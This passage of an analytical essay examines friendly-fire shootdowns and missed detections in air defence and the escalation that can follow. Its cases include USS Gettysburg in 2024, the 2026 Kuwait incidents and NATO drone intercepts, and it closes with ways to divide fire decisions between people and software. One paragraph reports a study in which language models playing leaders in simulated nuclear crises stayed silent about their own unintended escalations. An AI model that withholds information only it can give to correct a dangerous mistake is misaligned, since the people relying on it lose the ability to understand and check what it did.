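Twenty years after the Defense Science Board warned about problems with IFF and shared tracks, both contributed to another loss. Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile hit one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

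The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigators concluded that the shootdown was entirely avoidable. *Gettysburg* had been in the area for only four days. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and one official wished they had trained together for more than two days.

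Equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share tracks, had regular outages, including one of about three hours that evening. The strike group had done almost nothing to fix a series of faults in the IFF system. *Gettysburg*'s crew still believed both systems were working.

This belief would have led a crew unaware of the faults to treat silence as stronger evidence of a hostile track than it was. Suppose an enemy missile never answers an IFF query, and a friendly jet with a working IFF system fails to answer one query in 50. Silence then multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 50. If faults make friendly jets fail to answer half the time, silence multiplies the odds by only 2.

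The plan for the evening also changed when Houthi forces in Yemen responded to US strikes faster than the Navy had expected, and commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. *Gettysburg*'s captain was surprised and called his superiors to object. As aircraft returned, some radio messages went unanswered, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly jet had landed. Under that belief, a new track had zero probability of being friendly, and no favourable evidence could raise it.

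The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. That threat was plausible, as the strike group had shot down two such missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. *Gettysburg* has the same Aegis combat system as *Vincennes*, but nobody outside the Navy can tell from the published accounts whether a person or a program attached the "unknown" and "missile" labels. The case could therefore resemble either the Tornado, where the software's label was wrong, or Iran Air 655, where the crew misread correct data.

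At 11:25 p.m. a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The delay left other aircraft exposed while the crew still misunderstood the situation, but it probably did not cause the loss, because *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute of the first report.

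In its short public explanation, the U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates challenging a decision that looks wrong) on the cruiser. It did not mention the IFF and Link 16 faults described in the full investigation. The human and technical failures both matter, because a sailor needs some evidence to challenge an identification.

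### Two days in Kuwait

A defence can also fail because it never detects the attacker. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. Commanders had moved the soldiers' operations centre there from a nearby base to spread out possible targets.

The soldiers had sheltered in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof of the command post. The Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the Army's investigation found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US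 Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) identifies the weapon as a jet-powered Shahed.

This was a failure of detection. If the radar formed no track, a better classifier would not have helped, because it would have had nothing to label. The exception would be if a filter had discarded the drone's echoes before they reached the tracker, as NORAD's velocity gates had done with slow objects, but no public finding suggests this.

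The sensors behind an "all clear" limit how reliable it is. An empty radar screen reduces the odds that a drone is coming by a factor of ten if the radar detects nine in ten approaching drones, but hardly changes them if it detects only one in ten. The public accounts do not include the basis for the announcement at Port Shuaiba.

The Army and its soldiers disagree about whether the deaths were preventable. The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to protect its troops and that all US bases in Kuwait had layered defences. Soldiers told the Associated Press that commanders had known the port lacked defences against drones, and one told Army investigators, "We didn't have anything there." The investigation assigned no blame, according to ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026). One survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress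 for an independent investigation (Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026)).

About 21 hours after the drone hit, Kuwaiti forces made the opposite error and shot down three US F-15E fighters. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (US Central Command, 2026) gives the time as 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March, or 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. The command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistaken the jets for enemies during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that figures compiled by the US Congressional Research Service also count the three losses as friendly fire.

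Who fired is less certain. Three people familiar with initial reports told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. The defence news site TWZ (2026) could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage to one jet and the survival of every crew member, since air-to-air missiles carry smaller warheads than large ground-based ones. The claim was still uncorroborated in June, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes.

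No investigator has reported that the drone strike influenced the shootdown. News reports have mentioned the two events together, and forces that have just suffered an undetected attack may lower their threshold for firing, as Schelling's model would predict, but the connection is an inference. The US Army missed the drone, whereas Kuwaiti forces shot down the jets. Kuwaiti forces also had more immediate reasons to expect an enemy. Three Iranian pilots said on state television that they had bombed a US camp in Kuwait from two F-5 jets, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15Es. The pilots have an interest in taking credit, although CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft.

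No public finding attributes either event to a classifier. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published three days after the shootdown, presented the F-15E losses as a warning about AI weapons. The article offers no evidence that AI was involved and acknowledges that the cause was unknown. If one fighter pilot did shoot down all three aircraft, the relevant safeguards would include the fighter's IFF queries, instructions from controllers and perhaps visual identification by the pilot. Any of these could have failed without an error by classification software.

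### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

The latest case has produced even less information. On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. Two days later Central Command said that, according to a preliminary assessment, the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) described this as the military's first public explanation.

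The command said Iran's Revolutionary Guard had launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and US forces before the incident. It did not say whether anything hit the F-16, what the other crew thought they were targeting or what their equipment showed. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a wrong label, a right label attached to the wrong track or a weapon that locked on to the wrong aircraft. A full investigation is under way.

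### Expected attacks and missing records

Nearly all of these shootings took place while crews were facing or expecting real attacks. Most of the crews had some reason to think that an unidentified track was hostile, and the friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace as the threat. But these files, like those on airliners, record few near misses, so nobody can measure how much expecting an attack raises the risk of error. The 2003 war is the only one with even a rough count of friendly flights for comparison.

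A more specific common factor is poor communication between units. The Tornado's attackers lacked the wider air picture, the radar plane's crew in 1994 did not pass on what they knew, and *Gettysburg* had an unreliable data link. In all three cases, someone on the same side had information that could have corrected the identification. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether anyone had such information in the cases of the F-15Es and the F-16.

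| Event | Automation known to be present | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Rule-based missile classification, IFF | The Army board's full report; the battery's engagement mode |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic engagement of a reported missile | The Army board's full report |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Aegis, IFF, Link 16 | Many of the conclusions; who or what applied the labels |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Radar, which did not detect the drone | More than 50 blanked-out pages; why the sensors missed it |
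| F-15Es, 2026 | Not stated | The official cause; confirmation of who fired |
| F-16, 2026 | Not stated | The full investigation; whether a weapon hit the jet |

Militaries have released a good deal about training, communications and individual mistakes, but much less about how their software labels tracks. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot remains classified. Militaries have a sensible reason to protect the labeling criteria, since an enemy who knew them could design a missile or a flight path to fall outside them. But because of this secrecy, published investigations may overstate the role of human error relative to faulty software.

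## What happens after a mistaken shot or an intrusion

Friendly fire usually ends in an inquiry, because the unit that fired and the crew it hit serve the same government or allied ones. When the aircraft belongs to a rival, the rival's leaders have to judge whether the shot was a mistake and decide whether to retaliate. In the best-known cases since 1983, they protested, imposed sanctions or struck back on a limited scale, and none went to war over a single aircraft. The sample is small, though, and in 1964 a false alarm at sea helped draw the United States deeper into the Vietnam War.

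### From a wrong label to a crisis

Escalation is most direct when a country shoots at a harmless aircraft and the aircraft's owner retaliates. Failing to detect a real attack can also lead to escalation, because the attack may kill people and their government may then hit back. A false alarm can worsen a crisis even if nobody fires, if one side launches fighters or readies missiles and the other side sees this and does the same. A government may also correctly identify a military drone but blame the wrong country for it.

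*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a study for the US research organisation RAND, distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. *Accidental escalation* follows from an event that a government never intended, such as an attack on the wrong target after a misidentification. *Inadvertent escalation* follows from an intended action that crosses a threshold which matters to the opponent but which the government overlooked. A battery that shoots down an airliner labelled as a fighter may cause accidental escalation.

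The standard example of inadvertent escalation is political scientist Barry Posen's 1980s scenario of a conventional war in Europe. NATO would have had ordinary military reasons to attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines. But these attacks would have crippled Soviet early warning and reduced the Soviet ability to retaliate, so Soviet leaders might have feared a nuclear first strike and used their own nuclear weapons while they still could. A perfect classifier would not have helped, because nobody in this scenario misidentifies an object.

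Governments can reduce accidents with more reliable equipment, better training and clearer rules of engagement. To avoid inadvertent escalation, they also have to learn the opponent's thresholds and explain their own, but they may be unwilling to disclose theirs because it reveals where they feel vulnerable. The RAND study warns that measures to deter a deliberate attack can make accidents more likely. For example, extra missile batteries on high alert near a border might deter an attack but also increase the risk of an accident.

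Leaders can also escalate deliberately because of a false report. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked the US destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, *Maddox* and a second destroyer, *Turner Joy*, defended themselves for hours against further attacks that never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response, and Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force. A crew that had just been in a real fight had misread its sensors, and its government retaliated before anyone had established the facts. The supposed attackers were boats and no classifier was involved, but the same sequence could easily occur in air defence. The false report was not the only cause of the escalation, since the United States was already deeply involved in Vietnam.

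An accident in 1940 had a similar effect between countries already at war. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August, and the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night. According to the RAND study, this contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

### How governments responded to losses

After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines 007, President Ronald Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity and said no pilot could have mistaken the plane for anything but an airliner. Soviet leaders insisted that the plane had been spying. Both accounts made a mistake seem unlikely, yet the United States responded only with diplomatic measures and restrictions on air links, and it continued nuclear arms talks in Geneva. In 1984, ICAO members agreed to add an explicit rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight to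 the main aviation treaty.

Iran also treated the loss of Iran Air 655 as deliberate. It took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the US government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Iran did not openly retaliate with military force. Fifteen days after the shootdown, it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think Iran's leaders saw the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to join the war fully. If so, a false belief about American intentions helped to end the war, although Iran was also exhausted and losing ground. Some investigators later suspected that Iran had ordered the bombing of Pan Am 103 in December 1988 as revenge, but a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the attack.

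Turkey's two shootdowns of Russian aircraft in 2015 come closer to a controlled comparison. Lin-Greenberg (2022) notes in *Wargame of Drones* that Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace in October. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and fighters on the ground killed the pilot as he parachuted. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria and imposed economic sanctions on Turkey. It did not attack Turkey itself, a NATO member, and relations recovered after President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan expressed regret in June 2016.

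Besides having a crew, the jet was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, and its loss was much harder to ignore. Turkey defended the shot as a response to a violation of its airspace, so it was not a false alarm in the usual sense. But Erdoğan said Turkey might have acted differently had it known the jet was Russian. If that was true, identifying the jet as Russian could have prevented the crisis, even though its type and position were not in doubt.

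In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the lack of a crew kept the incident from starting a broader war. The lack of a crew clearly mattered, but the loss of the drone still nearly led to air strikes. Trump said he called them off ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that they might kill 150 people. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire on a crewed US aircraft flying nearby.

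Failing to recognize a hostile aircraft can also lead to retaliation. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. US officials at first said that the defenders might have confused it with a friendly drone returning to the base, but a later assessment suggested that nobody had detected it. Five days after the attack, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. If the first explanation was right, misidentifying one drone as friendly contributed to a much larger exchange. Correct identification might have given the soldiers time to take shelter or shoot at the drone, and the US government might then have had less reason to retaliate.

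### False warnings of a missile attack

False warnings of nuclear attack carried higher stakes, but the people who received them had better ways to check them. On 9 November 1979, NORAD computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launches. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused displays to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. The numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and the sensors again showed no launches.

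American forces raised their readiness in both alarms despite doubts about the warnings. Fighters took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain about the 1979 incident. Both alarms ended within minutes, so neither side had much time to react to the other's preparations. Escalation would be harder to avoid in a false alarm that lasted an hour.

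On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the loss of the Korean airliner, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains that he had learned to expect hundreds of simultaneous launches in a first strike, and that Oko had been on combat duty only since 1982. The article says the system reported four missiles, though most accounts give five. Its claim that his decision averted nuclear war is too strong, because his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch.

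Petrov's reasoning follows the likelihood ratio described earlier. A nuclear war was very unlikely to begin with a handful of missiles, but a new warning system was fairly likely to report a handful by mistake. Air-defence crews seldom have this advantage, because a real attack might consist of one drone or one low-flying missile. They also often have only one radar picture, whereas NORAD's officers could check a faulty display against the sensors that fed it.

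Time was short even for nuclear decisions. Documents from the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Carter and Reagan administrations included options for launching on warning in US nuclear war plans. A 1975 report estimated that US missiles would need about seven minutes after a presidential decision to reach high altitude. Any time officers spent checking an alarm left less time to decide.

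None of these systems used a modern learned classifier. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* gives a missile-launch detector trained on too little data as an example of a system where automation bias could be especially harmful. Petrov distrusted Oko partly because it was new. An officer whose system had been reliable for ten years would have had less reason to doubt a false alarm.

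### Why most of these incidents stopped

A mistaken shot can kill people without any leader's approval, but a war normally requires leaders to keep ordering attacks. Few wars in history have begun without policymakers' authorisation, according to an analysis from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. After most shootdowns, leaders had days to learn more and could respond with sanctions, lawsuits or strikes on someone else's forces. They also often had no interest in fighting. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft without permission from Moscow. President John F. Kennedy did not retaliate, but he said that if the Soviets fired on more planes, the United States should attack the missile sites in Cuba.

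This is somewhat reassuring about isolated mistakes, but much less so about several mistakes in quick succession or a false report that leaders believe. Johnson authorised the 1964 air strikes, so a requirement for political approval would not have stopped them.

The historical sample is also biased. Historians study a shootdown as a crisis that leaders managed if it ends peacefully, but if fighting spreads, the same kind of event may get only a brief mention in the history of a war, as the accidental bombing of London did. The bias is more severe for nuclear warnings, because a false alarm that led to a full nuclear exchange might leave no one to write about it.

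Even an unbiased sample would be small. If historians found 20 comparable shootdowns and none had led to war, the risk of war per shootdown could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The true risk is probably much lower, but even at 1 per cent per incident, the chance of at least one war over 50 independent incidents would be about 40 per cent. Drones are making incidents more common.

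### Wargames and surveys on retaliation

Unlike historians, researchers running a wargame can hold the crisis constant. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them randomly into seven teams. Each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and, for the other three, a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom died.

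All three teams that lost a crew recommended air strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be exactly those that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one player said. The teams that lost a crew also tried to limit the damage, for example by attacking a single missile launcher instead of Katunia's whole air-defence network.

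Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone did not explain the difference.

Real leaders may be more cautious than the players in Lin-Greenberg's games. When North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States responded with a massive mobilisation but no strikes. All of the players were on the American side, and Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of how Chinese or Russian officers would react. The games also involved a deliberate shot, so they do not test how much admitting an error would calm people down.

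Restraint after each loss does not necessarily make crises safer overall. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a drone when they expected little retaliation. If retaliation became a fifth as likely after each shootdown but shootdowns became five times as common, the expected number of retaliatory attacks would not change.

Blaming the software may not calm the other side either. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Lin-Greenberg and Michael Horowitz report two survey experiments with US national security experts. If a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, the experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only humans operated it. They may have thought it reckless to use such a weapon at all. They were also less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the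 intelligence, so an AI-based warning might be doubted more than a human one.

Newer work on automated error is mostly about who gets blamed. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, used three experiments on a representative US sample to study how a system's autonomy affects how much people blame drone operators for civilian deaths. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants on mistakes to which a person and a machine both contribute. These questions are useful to a court or an electorate, but a foreign government may hold the whole state responsible, however that state's citizens divide the blame.

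In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play leaders against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The rules sometimes made a model's action more severe than it had intended, and only that model was told. This happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, although the prompts encouraged the models to consider doing so.

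The number of accidents is weak evidence about AI. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, and that accidents could only make things worse. At 10 per cent, 20 such actions would produce at least one accident 88 per cent of the time. Payne describes the opponents' tendency to read accidents as intentional as a well-known human bias. That seems harsh, because most of the nuclear-level actions they saw were intentional. It is more worrying that the models that had the accident stayed silent, since only they could have corrected the mistake.

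### Drones over NATO territory

Since September 2025, NATO forces have repeatedly had to decide whether to shoot at real drones, some of which belonged to a country that NATO supports.

| Date | Place | Decision | Whose drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Poland | Shot down several | Russia's |
| September 2025 | Romania | Followed it and held fire | Russia's |
| May 2026 | Estonia | Shot it down | Ukraine's |
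| June and August 2026 | Latvia | Shot drones down | Ukraine's |
| 15 September 2026 | Lithuania | Shot it down over countryside | Undecided that day |
| November 2026 | Lithuania | Held fire near a city, then failed twice | Unknown, possibly Ukraine's |

Many other drones crossed the border without an engagement. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted 9 incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in all of 2025 and at least 15 more by late May 2026, about four times the monthly rate. The count includes drones found on the ground and is probably too low, because officials did not always say how many had crossed.

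#### When to shoot

The decision to fire depended heavily on what was on the ground below. In September 2025 Romanian pilots had permission to shoot but judged the risk to people and property too high. In Poland, a minister said that a missile from a defending aircraft had probably damaged a house. The drone over Lithuania a year later stayed in the country for about half an hour before Italian jets destroyed it in a remote rural area, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district* (2026). The military issued a yellow alert instead of a red one because it had judged that people needed to prepare but that no strike was imminent.

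Holding fire can also mean losing the best chance to shoot down a drone. Euronews' *'A restless and difficult night' in the Baltics* (2026) reported that four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons were moving from Belarus towards NATO's border one night in November 2026. Jet pilots identified one drone near the Lithuanian city of Kaunas but held fire because it was over an urban area. They were probably right to wait, but they did not get as good a chance again. They later tried twice to destroy the drone and failed, and it flew on into Latvia (Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026)). The remains of one missile landed in northern Lithuania.

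Over empty land, the decision under the cost rule depends mainly on whether anyone is aboard. A classifier that confused a light aircraft with a drone would therefore be far more dangerous there than one that confused a Russian drone with a Ukrainian one.

Crewed aircraft get different treatment from drones. When three Russian MiG-31 fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO jets intercepted them without firing, less than two weeks after shooting down drones over Poland. This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding, although the fighters may also have seemed less likely to attack than the drones.

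#### Whom to blame

The political response to a drone depends heavily on whose it is, and its route can be misleading about that. In June 2026 a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia. The army said the drone had entered from Russia because of Russian electromagnetic warfare, but did not name the country that had launched it. The Jerusalem Post nevertheless called it Russian in its headline, *French fighter jet shoots down Russian drone in NATO airspace*. By September, Sytas and Laizans (2026) counted it among the stray Ukrainian drones that NATO had shot down, in *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*.

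Ukraine says that Russian jamming pushes its drones off course. If so, Russia may be partly responsible for an intrusion by a Ukrainian drone, but no label on the track can show how much. Russia's foreign intelligence service has instead claimed that Ukraine planned to attack Russia from Latvian territory, which both Ukraine and Latvia deny.

After the September shootdown over Lithuania, Italy's defence minister said the drone "most probably came from Russia". Lithuania's defence minister wanted to examine the debris before saying whether the drone was Russian, and possibly a provocation, or belonged to another country. Waiting was the better approach, because the danger had passed and nothing required an immediate answer. Winnipeg Free Press' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026) reported that NATO's secretary-general had accused Russia of growing recklessness only the day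 before. Many people were therefore ready to believe the first explanation.

A similar delay had helped in November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports blamed Russia. NATO's leaders waited for an investigation and said the next day that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile.

Failing to stop an intruding drone can also cause a political crisis at home. On 7 May 2026 several drones entered Latvia from Russian territory, and one came down at an oil depot in Rēzekne. The political dispute that followed caused the government to fall. Leaders who remember this may prefer to shoot earlier, even if the next drone is also a stray Ukrainian one.

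Russia's public response to the shootdowns has been muted. After the drones over Poland, its defence ministry said it had not planned to hit any targets there, and it made no immediate comment on the shootdown over Lithuania. Governments can disown a drone more easily than a captured or dead pilot, which gives Russia a way to avoid retaliating but also makes it less politically risky to send another drone.

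## Controls inside the air-defence unit

The crew that could prevent a shootdown may have only seconds to act, while leaders usually have days to decide how to respond to one. The crew's rules, software and training therefore have to be in place before the track appears.

Militaries can divide the decision to fire between people and software in three ways. With *approval*, the system cannot fire until a person authorises the shot. With a *veto*, the system fires when a time limit runs out unless a person stops it first. With *bounded automatic fire*, the system fires at anything that meets conditions people set in advance, such as a speed, a sector of sky and a number of hours, and nobody reviews individual targets.

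Approval and a veto both let an operator prevent a shot, but they have different results when the operator does nothing. An operator who is busy with another track may fail to engage a threat under approval, or allow a mistaken shot under a veto. Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires approval, while its automatic mode gives the operator a veto. The standby order that followed the Tornado's loss in effect added an approval requirement to a veto system, until the tactical director's order removed that requirement.

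### How many seconds people get

The time available for human decisions is

distance / speed − time to form and label the track − interceptor's flight time

Suppose a radar detects an object 40 kilometres away, flying straight at the battery at 250 metres a second, roughly the speed of an airliner or a subsonic cruise missile. It will arrive in 160 seconds. If the system takes 30 seconds to form and label the track and the interceptor needs 40 to reach the target, 90 seconds remain for all the human steps combined. The crew might spend 10 seconds reading the display, 15 on another IFF query, 20 on a call to a neighbouring unit and 30 on getting permission from headquarters, which leaves 15 in reserve.

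The table makes the same deductions for other objects.

| Object | Speed | Distance when detected | Time to arrival | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | 10 km | 200 s | 130 s |
| Cruise missile or airliner | 250 m/s | 40 km | 160 s | 90 s |
| The same object, hidden by hills until it is close | 250 m/s | 20 km | 80 s | 10 s |
| Fast missile | 1,000 m/s | 60 km | 60 s | None |

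An interceptor needs less than 40 seconds to reach a close object, so the last two rows are slightly too pessimistic. The 90 seconds is generous because it assumes the interceptor hits just as the object arrives. Destroying the object 5 kilometres away would reduce that time by 20 seconds. Leaving time for a second missile would reduce it by up to 50 more, with 10 seconds to see whether the first one missed and 40 for the second flight. The crew would then have as little as 20 seconds.

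Several objects arriving together can leave an operator as short of time as one fast object. If ten such objects arrive at once, the crew still has only 90 seconds in all, so one operator taking 15 seconds per decision can deal with six. A system that needs approval to fire will not fire at the other four, even if they are all missiles, while a system that fires unless vetoed will fire at all four, even if one is an airliner. If checking a track takes 15 seconds, a 10-second veto period also gives the operator no real chance to object.

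### Orders on when to fire

Commanders can restrict a unit's fire by setting its *weapons control status*. Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

The weapons control status determines what a crew may do about an unidentified track. Suppose 100 friendly jets return through a defended area and two of them have broken IFF sets. Weapons free exposes both to fire, and would expose 50 jets if a fault silenced half the sets. Weapons tight protects the silent jets unless the crew wrongly identifies them as hostile, but it also protects any attacker that the crew can't identify.

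A stricter weapons control status might have changed fewer of the known cases than one would expect, because even weapons hold allows self-defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, and the captain of *Vincennes* believed a fighter was attacking his ship. To prevent those shots, an order would have had to restrict self-defence as well, as the Air Force's order to Patriot batteries did after the F/A-18 loss. Under such an order, a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile must wait for permission to fire while the missile approaches. Even the ordinary weapons hold of 1991 kept Patriot from contributing to defence against aircraft.

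Commanders can also reserve the decision to fire for a higher headquarters. This helps most when headquarters knows something the unit does not, such as a delayed airliner's departure time or a strike aircraft's route home. It helped little on *Vincennes*, where headquarters had only the ship's own report. It might have saved the Tornado, either because the battalion had the wider air picture or because waiting for an answer would have given the software time to reclassify the track.

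The loss of Ukraine International 752 exposed a weakness in this control. The Iranian operator's message did not get through, and he fired even though his instructions forbade it. A launcher that needed an electronic release from headquarters would have prevented him from firing. But if the link failed one time in 20, the unit would also be unable to fire at one attacker in 20. Letting the unit decide whenever the link is down would solve that problem, but it would remove the safeguard in the situation the Iranian operator faced.

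### What a label needs before it can lead to a shot

A unit can require two independent sources of identification before it fires. In the earlier two-sensor example, this raised precision from about 5 to 71 per cent and lowered detection only from 98 to 96 per cent, assuming the sensors' errors were independent. IFF silence would not have been an independent second source against the Tornado, because the software had already used it to label the jet a missile. A civilian transponder receiver would have provided an independent second source for Flight 752.

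The loss from the requirement can far exceed two percentage points when one source is missing. A low-flying cruise missile may be visible to only one radar, and an attacker who jams the second source can stop the battery from firing. A unit could relax the rule when a sensor fails, but it would then have the least protection against mistakes when its equipment was working worst, a position the crew of *Gettysburg* was in without knowing it.

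Software can also label a track "unknown", which blocks the launcher from firing at it automatically and sends it to a person. The crew then needs a next step, such as another query. The label is not enough without these measures. *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy", and *Gettysburg*'s screens showed friendly jets as "unknown" before the crew mistook one for a missile.

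The Tornado might still have been shot down under this rule, because it met the missile criteria and the software had no basis for flagging the classification as uncertain. Learned classifiers have a similar weakness. In the test with simulated 5G signals, the method for detecting unfamiliar drones did little better than guessing.

Blocking fire on unknown tracks also gives people more decisions to make when they have the least time. The detector of drone radio links described earlier deferred on 42 per cent of its scans. If a classifier deferred at the same rate on 20 objects in a raid, a person would have to decide on about eight. At 15 seconds each, those decisions would take 120 seconds, more than the 90 available. An attacker might also add to this workload by modifying a drone to look unfamiliar.

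### What the operator sees, and when

An operator can record a judgement before the machine's label appears. The console might hide the label for ten seconds while the operator marks the track as friendly, hostile or unclear, and then prompt another check if the label differs from the operator's judgement.

Suppose that hostile and friendly tracks are equally common, that the operator and the software are each right nine times in ten, and that their errors are independent. They agree on 82 per cent of tracks, and the answer they share is wrong about one time in 80. They disagree on the other 18 per cent, which need another look. If the operator sees the software's label first and adopts it, the two always agree, and the answer they share is wrong one time in ten.

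There is little evidence for this procedure. In the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, everyone identified the aircraft before seeing any advice, so the study cannot measure the effect of the order.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested several ways of dividing an online fact-checking task between people and an AI. The most accurate let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's estimate. Combining people's own probability estimates with the AI's would have been barely more accurate.

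That result doesn't transfer easily to air defence. It assumes that the AI's probabilities are well calibrated and that both kinds of error are equally bad. A confident "hostile" label would go through without review just as a confident "bird" label would, even though it leads to a missile launch. A unit could automate only the confident harmless labels, which would spare operators from reviewing thousands of birds, but it would then miss any attacker that the software confidently labelled harmless.

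Operators also need enough information to judge a track independently. Many consoles show a symbol, a number and a label. A more useful display would also show whether the aircraft had climbed or descended over the last minute, when it last answered an IFF query, whether its track had broken, and whether its identity came from a sensor or was entered by a colleague. Such a display would include the climb-or-descent indicator that Crowe recommended after the loss of Iran Air 655, and would have shown that a colleague had typed the "F-14" tag on *Vincennes*. On *Gettysburg*, a warning that IFF was unreliable would have given the crew reason to infer less from the lack of a reply.

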